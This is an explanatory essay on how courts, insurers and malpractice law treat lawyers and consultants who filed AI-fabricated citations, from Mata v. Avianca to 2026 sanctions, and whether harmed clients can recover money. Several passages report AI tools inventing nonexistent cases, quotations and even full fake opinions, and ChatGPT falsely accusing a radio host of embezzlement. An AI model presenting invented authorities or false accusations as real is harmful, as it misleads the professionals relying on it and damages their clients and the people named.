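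In a rare exception, Garner v. Kadince (2025), the Utah Court of Appeals ordered a lawyer to refund what the client had paid for a petition containing a fake case. The lawyer also had to pay the opponent's fees and give $1,000 to a legal charity. A refund like this compensates the client only a little, since it returns the price of the bad work but not anything the client lost because of it.

### From Mata v. Avianca to Johnson v. Dunn

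Mata v. Avianca (2023) set the early standard for penalties. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. His lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so one of them used ChatGPT. According to Charlotin, their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

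Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 together, payable to the court, and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The letter was all Mata got from the sanction. On the same day, Castel dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late under the treaty on international flights. The fake cases may not be why Mata lost, since the real law was against him.

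Most judges stayed near or below that amount for the next two years. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama listed earlier fines of $500 to $5,000 and concluded that they were not working. She reasoned that if they were, there would not be so many cases to cite.

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Alabama's former prisons commissioner, Jefferson Dunn, for failing to protect him from repeated stabbings. A large firm, Butler Snow, represented Dunn. One partner, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added the results to draft motions, against the firm's policy. William Cranford, who filed the motions, checked the additions only for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, who led the group, let his name go on both motions, assuming somebody else had checked them. Johnson's lawyers found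 five false citations in the motions.

Rule 11 doesn't cover motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco used her inherent power. She found that all three lawyers had been so reckless that their conduct amounted to bad faith. She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and ordered them to send her ruling to the client, opponent and judge in each of their pending cases. The firm pointed out that real decisions supported the same legal points, but she called this "pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty. She was right to refuse, because a lighter penalty would encourage lawyers to skip checking whenever they felt sure of the law.

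This order required no one to pay anything, so Johnson got no money for his lawyers' work in exposing the citations. His lawsuit also stopped for another 30 days while Dunn's new lawyers prepared. Dunn lost little, because the state attorney general had other lawyers ready to defend him.

The lawyers' other clients may have gained the most. Before the ruling, Butler Snow hired another firm to check the work of the five lawyers who had appeared on the motions. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that 28 lawyers reviewed more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other false ones. A firm expecting a $1,000 fine would have had much less reason to pay for that review.

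### Harsher penalties in 2026

Some penalties rose sharply in early 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports a $30,000 fine from the Sixth Circuit and a record total of about $110,000 in fines and costs in Oregon. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Alabama imposed $55,000 in sanctions, partly over AI errors, and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

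In June, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi removed the lawyers on both sides of a contract dispute. She explains in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) that Tom Withers, himself a Louisiana lawyer, had sued the city over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI without checking the results and a local lawyer who allowed their signature on the briefs without checking them. The city's briefs cited four nonexistent cases and Withers's cited two. Neither side noticed the other's fake cases, so the judge found them all herself.

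Aycock fined Withers's main lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, $2,500 and the city's main lawyer, Kathryn Williams, $3,500, and barred both from her district for two years. The local lawyers had to pay $1,000 each. All $8,000 went to the court. Aycock had already cancelled the trial, which was due to start on 23 March. She gave Withers until 7 August to find a new lawyer or say that he would represent himself. If he did neither, she would dismiss his case. She accepted that losing their lawyers could hurt both clients, but wrote that minor hardship "must yield to the seriousness of the misconduct here".

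Withers could at least consider representing himself, though that is a poor option for most clients. Judge Aycock could have reduced the harm by leaving Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, in place. Ridgeway had been careless, but Aycock found no bad faith. After the errors came out, Ridgeway had checked every citation in Withers's filings, so she probably knew the problems in the file better than any replacement would. Aycock removed her because local lawyers are supposed to supervise visiting ones, but a fine alone would have made that point.

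The Ohio Supreme Court went further in November, when it indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four nonexistent cases for a security company that was suing the city. When the federal judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The judge declined to hold her client in contempt and ordered Wilson to pay $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

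The suspension is weak evidence of the usual penalty for an AI error, because the disciplinary case covered five client matters. A couple had already won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roof dispute. Discipline probably protects future clients from someone with this record, though the suspension came about a year and a half after the false citations.

Long suspensions are not entirely new either. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day in November 2023, with all but 90 days on probation. He had discovered his fake citations before a hearing, said nothing to the judge and then blamed an intern.

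### Ayinde v Haringey

English courts can direct money to the client. Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, brought a claim against the London borough of Haringey for failing to house him. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. In April 2025 a High Court judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

This was a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay legal costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. A judge can make one in favour of the lawyer's own client as well as the opponent. A client whose barrister files a worthless document could therefore recover the cost of preparing it without a separate lawsuit. The order offers more than Rule 11 does, though it doesn't cover the value of a lost claim.

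Two senior judges considered the case again in June 2025, together with Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank. In Al-Haroun, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had found them himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on his research without checking it. The judges referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. They thought Ayinde's barrister, who denied using AI, had done enough to justify contempt proceedings, but they did not start any, partly because she was very junior and there were open questions about who had supervised her.

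The judges also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors. This could help clients more than another fine on a junior lawyer, since supervisors decide how much time the junior has and which databases the junior can use.

### Most penalties are still small

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only suspected. Most of the people who relied on invented material had no lawyer.

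Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and found 587 American entries that involved lawyers. Only 158 of these recorded a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. Only 69 reached the $5,000 paid in Mata, even though the figures include opponents' legal fees. Charlotin had marked 116 of the 587 entries, about a fifth, as involving a professional sanction. The harshest penalties have become much harsher since 2023, but a typical lawyer in the database still loses little or no money.

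It is much harder to tell how often the client lost something. The database records outcomes as free text, not in fixed categories. In 18 consecutive entries for American lawyers from 22 April to 6 May 2026, Charlotin lists three briefs that judges struck in whole or in part. In four other entries, the judge had so far only demanded an explanation. The entry for *Ibach v. Stewart* lists costs, a filing restriction and a referral to the bar, but leaves out the dismissal of the clients' appeal. A count based on these descriptions would be too low.

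Some clients lose nothing. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who submit fake citations sometimes still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

### Do the penalties deter lawyers?

The large number of recorded cases is weaker evidence that fines don't work than Manasco claims. That number depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often the tools invent things, how often lawyers check, and how often someone catches the error and a judge writes about it. Fines mainly affect how often lawyers check. If AI use grew tenfold while fines made lawyers twice as careful, the number of cases would still rise fivefold, even though the fines had prevented half of the errors.

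The quarterly count has started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, but that figure covers little more than half the quarter and will grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. Meanwhile, AI use seems to have increased. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If AI use among lawyers in general followed the same pattern, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings now leads to a recorded case.

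The decline fits deterrence, since penalties became harsher at about the same time. But Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which would produce the same decline even if lawyers were as careless as before. We can't tell from the number of cases alone which explanation is right.

A better test would compare random samples of court filings from before and after a harsh ruling, both in the court that issued it and in similar courts that kept to small fines. Researchers would run the same citation checker on every filing, so that better detection could not change the result. New models reach every court at once, so a larger fall in citation errors in the strict court would be evidence of deterrence. The comparison might still understate deterrence, because many lawyers work in several courts and they all read the same news.

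Lawyers and people who represent themselves can use the same chatbots, and judges can fine either, but only lawyers can lose a licence to practise. If professional discipline works, the lawyers' share of new cases should therefore fall. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put that share at about 40 per cent of 1,058 American cases in June. Vaquill's October figures work out at 39 per cent of 1,492. The share hardly moved in the months after the large penalties of the spring. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, since the June figure is rounded, four months is a short time, and many of the October cases involved briefs that lawyers had filed before those penalties.

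Individual lawyers do not always learn from being caught, either. Kathleen Wilson was questioned in open court, and in January 2026 she apologised to Aycock. But in March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy case that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and the judge there sanctioned her too.

Even if sanctions work, they mostly deter the errors that people catch. A lawyer who fears a fine will make sure that every cited case exists, but has no new reason to look for a witness whom an AI summary left out. Fear of fines could even make the lawyer more likely to miss that witness, if checking citations leaves less time to read the evidence. That may still be worthwhile overall, but it doesn't help the client whose witness was missed.

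Sanctions can also affect what lawyers do after they discover a mistake. In LNU v. Blanche, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Vaquill notes that the court might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief. If courts reliably reduced penalties for early confession, clients would benefit directly, because a judge can repair an error more easily while the case is still open. Without that reduction, a harsh penalty gives lawyers a reason to hide their mistakes.

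### Should the present client pay for deterrence?

The defence of harsh sanctions is that one client's hardship may spare many others. If removing four lawyers in Mississippi makes a few hundred more lawyers check their briefs, a delay for Withers and the city may be justified. Fake citations also take court time from people in unrelated cases. There is little evidence that sanctions make lawyers check their citations, but checking takes so little effort that even a modest threat may persuade some to do it.

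The client should not necessarily bear the harm from a professional's error. In Lacey v. State Farm, a 2025 California insurance case, two law firms submitted a brief with false citations and then a revised version that was still wrong. According to the part of the order reproduced in Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts*, the official handling the dispute struck the plaintiff's briefs on the issue and denied the plaintiff's request for documents and a fuller list of what the insurer was withholding. The firms also had to pay the other side $31,100, which gave them a good reason to be careful next time. Denying the request for documents, however, mainly weakened the case of the plaintiff, who had written neither brief.

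Striking the brief itself is easier to defend, since a judge can't rely on false law. But the judge can also allow a short replacement and make the lawyer pay for the opponent's wasted work and the client's new brief. Manasco quoted an appeals court's view that a court's inherent power exists partly to make "the non-violating party whole". Courts usually take that to mean the opponent, but a client who knew nothing about the AI tool hasn't violated anything either.

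Removing a lawyer is harder to do without hurting the client, because someone has to pay for the new lawyer's time reading the file. Ordering the old lawyer to refund fees, as in Utah, would cover part of that cost. Judges should also consider whether the client wants to keep the lawyer. Some clients would rather have a chastened lawyer who knows the case than a new one who doesn't, and they may be right when trial is a few weeks away. Manasco saw this as a weakness of fines, because they lose much of their force when the client keeps the lawyer. That criticism is fair when the client is a state agency with its own legal staff, but less fair when the client has little money and no one else to turn to.

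The easiest useful measure is to tell the client about the error. Castel required this in 2023, and three of the 18 entries from spring 2026 list an order to notify the client or send them the ruling. Judges could do this in every case. A client who knows about the error can change lawyers, ask for the fees back or sue. Otherwise, they may miss the deadline for suing.

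## Can the client recover money from the professional?

A client who finds out about a delegated AI error in time can bring a malpractice claim, a lawsuit for money against a professional whose negligence caused a loss. Justice Harlan relied on this possibility in *Link* when he upheld the dismissal of an injury case over a missed conference. For most clients, a malpractice claim is a poor substitute for the case they lost, because they have to prove that they would have won that case and many of the lawyers they could sue have no insurance.

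### Duty, breach, causation and loss

The client has to prove that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, that the lawyer breached it by working less carefully than a reasonably competent lawyer would, that the breach caused harm, and that a court can put a value on the harm. Lawyers and clients rarely dispute the duty. A lawyer generally owes no such duty to the other side, so an opponent who paid to expose invented cases has to ask the judge to award legal fees instead.

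Breach is easy to prove if the lawyer cited a case that does not exist, especially if a judge has already found that the lawyer never looked it up. It is harder to prove when an AI summary left something out, because the lawyer can argue that spot-checking was reasonable, as with a claim of ineffective assistance.

A client who sues a lawyer usually needs an expert witness to testify about what a competent lawyer would have done. Levin (2019), in a review of Herbert Kritzer and Neil Vidmar's book *When Lawyers Screw Up*, writes that these experts are typically lawyers who charge by the hour. Levin adds that some states give clients little time to sue, and that clients may discover the harm only after the deadline. Clients who win can usually recover financial losses but nothing for distress.

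### The case within a case

If the error happened in a lawsuit, the client has to prove that competent work would have produced a better result. Lawyers call this the case within a case, because the malpractice jury often has to hear the original dispute as well.

Suppose Affable Avenue, the toy seller that lost by default in *Flycatcher*, sued its lawyer, Steven Feldman. The false citations clearly caused the default judgment. But Affable would also have to show that it had a good defence to the trademark claims, or that it would have owed less after a proper trial. Feldman's best response would be to argue that his former client had infringed the trademark. He would know the weaknesses in its defence, and confidentiality rules let a lawyer reveal what is reasonably necessary to answer a client's accusation.

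The requirement stops clients from collecting money for cases they were bound to lose. Roberto Mata, whose claim against Avianca came too late, probably could not have recovered anything for his lawyers' invented citations.

The test works badly for settlements. Suppose an AI tool undervalues an injury claim and the lawyer advises the client to accept $40,000. The client then has to prove what a trial that never took place would have awarded, or what the other side would have agreed to pay. *Settlement Malpractice*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that comparing court outcomes in this way shields lawyers from almost all accountability for how they negotiate.

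### A 45 per cent chance of winning

Suppose a client has a $100,000 claim and a 45 per cent chance of winning it with a competent brief. The lawyer's AI tool leaves out the best precedent, the lawyer doesn't notice, and the chance falls to 15 per cent. The error lowers the claim's expected value from $45,000 to $15,000, an expected loss of $30,000.

When a client loses a case after a lawyer's error, most American courts ask whether the client would more likely than not have won without the error. A client who had a 45 per cent chance of winning $100,000 would therefore recover nothing from the lawyer, while one with a 55 per cent chance would recover the full amount.

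Of 100 such clients, 45 would have won with good briefs, but only 15 won with bad ones. The error cost 30 clients $100,000 each, or $3 million in total, but nobody can tell which of the 85 clients who lost they are. If every court applies the rule to the same 45 per cent estimate, the lawyers pay none of the $3 million.

The rule is a little less harsh in practice, because a malpractice jury that hears the original dispute again does not start from an agreed figure for the client's chances. A client with a 45 per cent chance of winning before the first jury may have a similar chance before the second. But the client has to find a lawyer who will pay for experts and a trial at worse than even odds.

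Some courts award damages for the lost chance itself, mostly in medical cases. In Herskovits v. Group Health (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. The Washington Supreme Court let the claim go to a jury even though the patient would probably have died anyway. Roughly half of American states now accept some version of this approach for patients. Others, including Texas and Maryland, have rejected it.

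American courts have mostly declined to extend loss-of-chance damages from patients to lawyers' clients. In *Daugert v. Pappas*, decided two years after *Herskovits*, a lawyer had missed the deadline for asking the Washington Supreme Court to review a case. The jury put the client's lost chance of success at 20 per cent. The court refused to award a matching share of the damages, because a judge could work out whether the appeal would have succeeded. That reasoning is good when the lost case depended on a question of law, but weaker when it depended on which witness a jury would have believed.

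In England, clients can recover damages from a solicitor for a lost chance if it was real and substantial. In Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association (1958), solicitors missed the deadline for a widow's claim over her husband's death by electrocution. The court awarded her £2,000 of a possible £3,000, although nobody could be sure that she would have won. Patients generally cannot get damages for a lost chance, because in Gregg v Scott (2005) the House of Lords refused damages to a man whose chance of recovery had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent. French courts allow such claims against both lawyers and doctors.

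The lost-chance approach is fairer to the client in the example, but it has drawbacks. Almost anyone who loses a lawsuit could claim that a better brief would have raised the odds a little. Courts applying the approach consistently would also have to award less to clients with strong cases, so that someone who lost an 80 per cent chance would get $80,000 instead of $100,000. Most lawyers would still not find the 45 per cent case worth bringing, because American malpractice lawyers typically take a third of what the client recovers, here $10,000.

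### Convicted clients

People convicted of crimes face more obstacles. Levin reports that many jurisdictions require them to prove they were actually innocent. California also requires them to get the conviction overturned first, under its Supreme Court's decisions in Wiley v. County of San Diego (1998) and Coscia v. McKenna & Cuneo (2001). A California prisoner can file the malpractice suit before the deadline and ask the judge to pause it while another court considers the conviction.

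The court in *Wiley* reasoned that a guilty person's punishment results from the crime, not from the lawyer's negligence, and that the criminal courts can already correct a lawyer's errors. This reasoning is persuasive when a guilty client complains that a better lawyer would have won an acquittal, but much less so when the complaint is about the sentence. The client in the earlier example refused a five-year plea offer because of bad AI research and got fifteen years. Even if the client is guilty, the crime does not explain the extra ten years. John Farris, whose appointed lawyer filed the CoCounsel drafts, would have the same problem in a state with the innocence rule, because he pleaded guilty and was challenging only his sentence.

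Some courts have rejected the innocence requirement or made exceptions to it. The Kansas Supreme Court rejected it in 2015, and the Iowa Supreme Court did so in 2016. In Powell v. Associated Counsel for the Accused, a Washington appeals court made an exception for a man who had served more than the maximum sentence for his offence.

Even an innocent person may recover little. In the earlier example of the missing neighbour, the convicted man can win a new trial under *Strickland* by showing a reasonable probability of a different verdict. To win money, he normally has to meet a higher standard and show that an acquittal was more likely than not. Even if he does, in New York or Virginia he can't recover anything from the lawyer for his years in prison, because courts there treat lost liberty as a non-financial harm. Levin cites *Dombrowski v. Bulson* (2012), in which New York's highest court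 applied this rule to a man whose conviction a federal judge had set aside because of his lawyer's errors. He can still recover lost wages, but many defendants with appointed lawyers earned little before their arrest.

A client with an appointed lawyer may not be able to sue at all. However, when a federal prisoner sued his court-appointed lawyer in Ferri v. Ackerman (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law did not protect the lawyer from a state malpractice claim. Judges and prosecutors have immunity because they serve the public at large, whereas an appointed defence lawyer serves one client, as a privately hired lawyer does.

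The Court used similar reasoning against the client in Polk County v. Dodson (1981). Russell Dodson sued an Iowa public defender who had withdrawn from his appeal because she considered it frivolous. He sued under the federal statute that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while acting for a state. The Court held that a public defender doing ordinary defence work does not act for the state, even though the government pays her salary, because her job is to oppose the state.

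Federal law gives public defenders' clients no claim against their defenders and gives the defenders no immunity, so each state decides whether these clients can sue. Minnesota's Supreme Court granted public defenders immunity in 1993, and an Illinois statute protects them from negligence claims but not from claims of wilful misconduct. Defenders cannot turn away clients when they have too many, and damages would come out of scarce public money. These are good reasons not to bankrupt an individual defender, but weaker reasons to deny the client any compensation when the office selected the AI tool and set the caseload.

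### Who gets paid

Most malpractice claims against lawyers end without payment. The Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *Legal Malpractice Report 2023* gives unusually detailed figures because state law requires insurers to report every claim they close. The categories in the table overlap because the department sorted the same claims by area of law, by task and by alleged error.

| Claims closed in Missouri, 2014–2023 | Closed | Paid | Share paid | Average payment |
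|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,377 | 455 | 33% | $164,478 |
| Failure to know or apply the law | 151 | 55 | 36% | $158,675 |
| Inadequate investigation | 101 | 42 | 42% | $194,266 |
| Work on appeals | 22 | 3 | 14% | $69,167 |
| Criminal cases | 55 | 9 | 16% | $277,194 |

Insurers would probably put most AI errors under failure to apply the law or inadequate investigation, where clients were paid slightly more often than average. But invented citations often turn up in appeals, and payment rates are low for both appeals and criminal cases. The numbers for those two categories are small, and the data cover only lawyers with insurance.

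Clients who were paid nearly always settled. Insurers made 442 of the 455 payments before any trial or hearing, including 190 before the client had filed a lawsuit. Of the 114 claims that went through court proceedings, only 12 led to a payment. A client therefore has a fair chance of a settlement if there is clear proof that an insured lawyer made an expensive mistake. Disputed claims are likely to take a long time and unlikely to lead to a payment.

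The national data include less about payment. The American Bar Association collects claims data from insurers every few years, and its newest study covers 2020 to 2023. According to Swiss Re Corporate Solutions' *ABA Profile of Legal Malpractice Claims Study 2020-2023* (2024), disputes over estates and trusts made up about 14 per cent of claims, and errors in settlement negotiations and in starting cases on time became more common. Attorney at Law Magazine's *The Risky Business of Transactions, Deals and Transfers of Wealth* notes that the study generally leaves out the biggest firms. The study also ends in 2023, the year of Mata v. Avianca, which is too early to show much about AI.

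In Ontario, where lawyers in private practice must carry insurance, about 89 per cent of the claims closed in 2025 ended with no compensation to the client, according to practicePRO's *Preparedness Above All* (2026). The insurer, LAWPRO, paid C$46.6 million in compensation that year, less than half of its C$102.6 million in total claims costs. An unpaid claim does not always leave the client with a loss, however. A claim can be only a lawyer's warning to the insurer that something went wrong, and Kritzer and Vidmar found that insurers sometimes get the original problem fixed, so that no loss remains.

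These figures also leave out everyone who never made a claim. The malpractice lawyers Kritzer and Vidmar interviewed wanted potential damages of at least $100,000 before they would take a case, and one wanted $5 million. In Missouri, the median payment was $24,351 for claims against lawyers practising alone and $34,034 for claims against firms of two to five. The client who lost $30,000 in expected value therefore has a claim of ordinary size, but an experienced malpractice lawyer would usually turn it down as too small.

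Many lawyers also have no insurance. When Levin wrote in 2019, only Oregon and Idaho required it. Levin reports that 41 per cent of solo lawyers in Illinois and, in an older survey, 63 per cent in Texas had none. The figure for all Texas lawyers was 36 per cent, according to Susan Fortney's review of the same book on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Experienced malpractice lawyers almost never sue an uninsured lawyer, because even a good case may end in an unpaid judgment.

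The same kinds of practice produce most of the known AI errors. Stanford CIS (2025), a study from a research centre at Stanford Law School, examined 114 American cases in which lawyers had filed AI fabrications and found that about 90 per cent of the firms were solo or small practices. The study didn't cover whether these firms were insured, but their clients are more likely than a large company to find that their lawyer has no insurance.

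A client who wins in court may still be unable to collect the money. Arleesha Wilson, the Ohio lawyer who lost the malpractice case over a roof, owed more than $647,000 in judgments when the state's Supreme Court suspended her, Court News Ohio reported. Other lawyers put their homes in a spouse's name or declare bankruptcy.

Client protection funds rarely compensate clients for a professional's AI errors. Every American state has some arrangement, usually paid for by the profession, for repaying clients whose lawyers steal from them. These funds generally cover dishonesty but not negligence, so a client who loses a claim because the lawyer trusted a chatbot can't apply.

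### Claims over AI errors

Clients and former clients have begun to make claims involving AI. The insurance broker EPIC surveys senior claims staff at 13 insurers that together cover more than 80 per cent of the 200 highest-earning American law firms. Seven of the 13 said in 2026 that AI-related claims had increased over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, the survey's author, said that insurers had worried about AI in earlier years but had not seen claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

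The survey doesn't count the claims, describe the errors or report who received money. No public report describes an American court ordering a lawyer to pay a client malpractice damages over an AI error. Three years is not long for a malpractice case, since the original lawsuit often has to finish first. Insurers also usually settle clear claims privately, and many clients harmed by an omission presumably don't know about it.

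Misusing AI can also hurt the party bringing a malpractice suit. Reaves Law Firm, in Memphis, sued the law firm Baker Donelson for malpractice after losing an employment case that ended in a judgment of more than $3.6 million. Reaves then misused AI in its filings, which contained made-up quotations, and has to pay Baker Donelson as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026). That dispute did not begin with an AI error, but a client suing over one has reason to check the new lawyer's citations.

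### Insurance policies that exclude AI

A lawyer's insurance may not cover the error. Policyholder Pulse reports that the insurer Hamilton has used wording that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI. Berkley has drafted a similar exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. Brokers told the publication in May 2026 that they had seen some sweeping exclusions on lawyers' policies and expected more.

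Insurance exclusions for AI are still unusual. A broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* said that the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion. AIG and Berkley have asked regulators to approve broad exclusions, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that an insurer that gets approval may not use the wording. Some insurers instead cap what they will pay for AI claims. Most policies do not mention AI at all, so an ordinary negligence claim should normally be covered.

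An insurer can still dispute a claim under a policy that has no AI exclusion. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that an insurer might argue that a professional who passed on AI output without any supervision never provided a "professional service". If courts accepted this argument, the most careless lawyers would have no cover. Courts should be reluctant to accept it, because clients pay their lawyers to check the output, and failing to do so is ordinary professional negligence.

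Proof that the lawyer pasted in a chatbot's answer is excellent evidence of negligence, but under a broad exclusion it may also release the insurer from paying. The client could accurately describe the mistake as a failure to read the cited cases. If the exclusion is worded as broadly as Hamilton's, though, that may not help once the lawyer testifies about how the brief was written.

### Patients

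A patient harmed by a doctor's AI tool has to prove the same four elements. Suppose a radiologist relies on software that misses a tumour, and the delayed diagnosis cuts the patient's chance of survival from 45 to 15 per cent. The patient or the family has to show that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour unaided or checked the software's result. If the patient dies, a court in a state that accepts lost-chance claims can award about 30 per cent of the damages for the death. A client whose chance of winning a lawsuit fell by the same amount because of a lawyer's error would usually get nothing.

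Patients have other advantages. They can normally recover for pain as well as financial loss, though some states cap the amount. Many states require doctors to carry insurance, and a hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Patients don't have to prove that they would have won an earlier lawsuit.

But causation can be just as hard to prove in medical cases, since the disease might have killed the patient anyway. Breach may also be harder to prove than with an invented citation, because two careful radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow. A doctor who followed a well-tested tool may therefore have acted reasonably even though the tool was wrong.

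### Clients who can refuse to pay

Some clients get money back without suing. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report to the federal employment department. An academic, Christopher Rudge, had noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI system. The government did not have to prove negligence or any loss beyond a defective report.

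Deloitte's refund went to the department that bought the report, which was about an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Those recipients had no contract with Deloitte. The department said the errors did not change the report's findings or recommendations, so there is no evidence that recipients were harmed. But if a false citation had led to someone losing benefits, the refund would not have compensated them.

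The Chicago Housing Authority had similar leverage over the law firm Goldberg Segalla, which cited a fake case while defending the authority in a lead-poisoning lawsuit. The firm had billed the authority more than $389,900. Weilbacher (2025) reported that the authority said it would not be billed for any work related to the AI error.

A large client can threaten to send its future work elsewhere, which Levin identifies as a major advantage over individuals, who may hire a lawyer once in their lives. It can also insist in advance that the lawyer disclose AI use and carry insurance that covers it. This leverage protects a large client from small losses without a lawsuit. But if the client loses a $10 million case because of the error, a refund of the fee for one brief will not be enough, and it will have to prove the case within a case like any other client.

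An individual client can still withhold payment, ask for a refund, or ask before signing whether the lawyer has insurance and whether the policy excludes AI. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't have a client agree to give up future malpractice claims unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. A form consenting to AI use therefore should not prevent a later suit.

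A defendant with an appointed lawyer owes no fee that they could withhold. When the Sixth Circuit refused to pay Farris's lawyer, the government kept the money.

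## Can the client recover money from the maker of the tool?

A client whose lawyer has no insurance and no savings may want to sue the company that made the AI tool, which usually has far more money. The claim will probably fail if the client lost only money. No public report shows a court ordering a tool maker to compensate a professional's client for an error in work the professional delegated to AI. A patient with a physical injury has a better chance, especially in the European Union, where new liability rules for software take effect on 9 December 2026.

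### No contract with the tool maker

The law firm buys the tool, so normally only the firm can sue for a broken promise about how well it works. Contract law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a promise made for their benefit, and a client could argue that the firm bought the tool to serve its clients. But courts generally require proof that both the firm and the maker intended the client to have that right, and commercial software terms often exclude it.

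Misleading advertising is an equally weak basis for a client's claim. LexisNexis once promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. A lawyer who bought the product because of that promise might have a complaint, but a client who never saw the advertisement did not rely on it. Regulators can act without a contract. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, but those subscribers had bought the service themselves.

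The lack of a contract matters much less if someone is physically hurt. In MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a car manufacturer over a collapsed wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Other American courts followed.

### The tool makers' terms

Tool makers' standard terms make the customer responsible for checking the output. Under Thomson Reuters's general terms, the customer is "solely responsible" for reviewing output and for any decision based on it. LexisNexis supplies its online services "as is", without a warranty of accuracy. Both generally limit what they will pay a customer to about a year's fees. OpenAI's terms for individual users warn against treating ChatGPT's output as "a sole source of truth" or a substitute for professional advice, and require users to check it. They limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100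 or a year's payments.

OpenAI changed its usage policies on 29 October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice, according to a complaint that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed against it. The policy allows such advice when a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A lawyer can therefore still use ChatGPT for a client's case, but OpenAI can argue that the lawyer was supposed to catch any error.

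The client never accepted these terms, so the limits on payment should not bind the client, but the warnings could still weaken the client's claim. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge rejected Walters's defamation claim, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and the journalist had not believed the story. The warnings counted against Walters even though he had taken no part in the conversation.

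A client suing for negligence could argue that the defamation case does not apply, because defamation depends on what a reader would believe. The client would have to show that the maker took too little care. A general warning that any answer may be wrong is only weak evidence of care, because it does not help a lawyer find the wrong answers.

### The financial-loss rule

Negligence law often denies compensation to people who lost only money and had no contract or other special relationship with the defendant. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The court saw no sensible way to limit who could sue if it allowed claims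 for lost income alone.

A lost lawsuit is usually a purely financial loss too. The client in the earlier example, whose chance of winning $100,000 fell from 45 to 15 per cent, suffered no injury to body or property. Wrongful imprisonment is harder to classify because the loss of liberty is not purely financial.

The client's best response is that some relationships are close enough to create a duty. In Biakanja v. Irving (1958), a notary who was not a lawyer prepared a will and failed to have it properly witnessed. The woman who should have inherited the whole estate received one-eighth of it. The California Supreme Court let her recover the difference from the notary, because the will was meant to benefit her and her loss was easy to foresee. A client could argue that a legal research tool likewise exists to prepare work for clients, whose losses can't exceed what their cases were worth.

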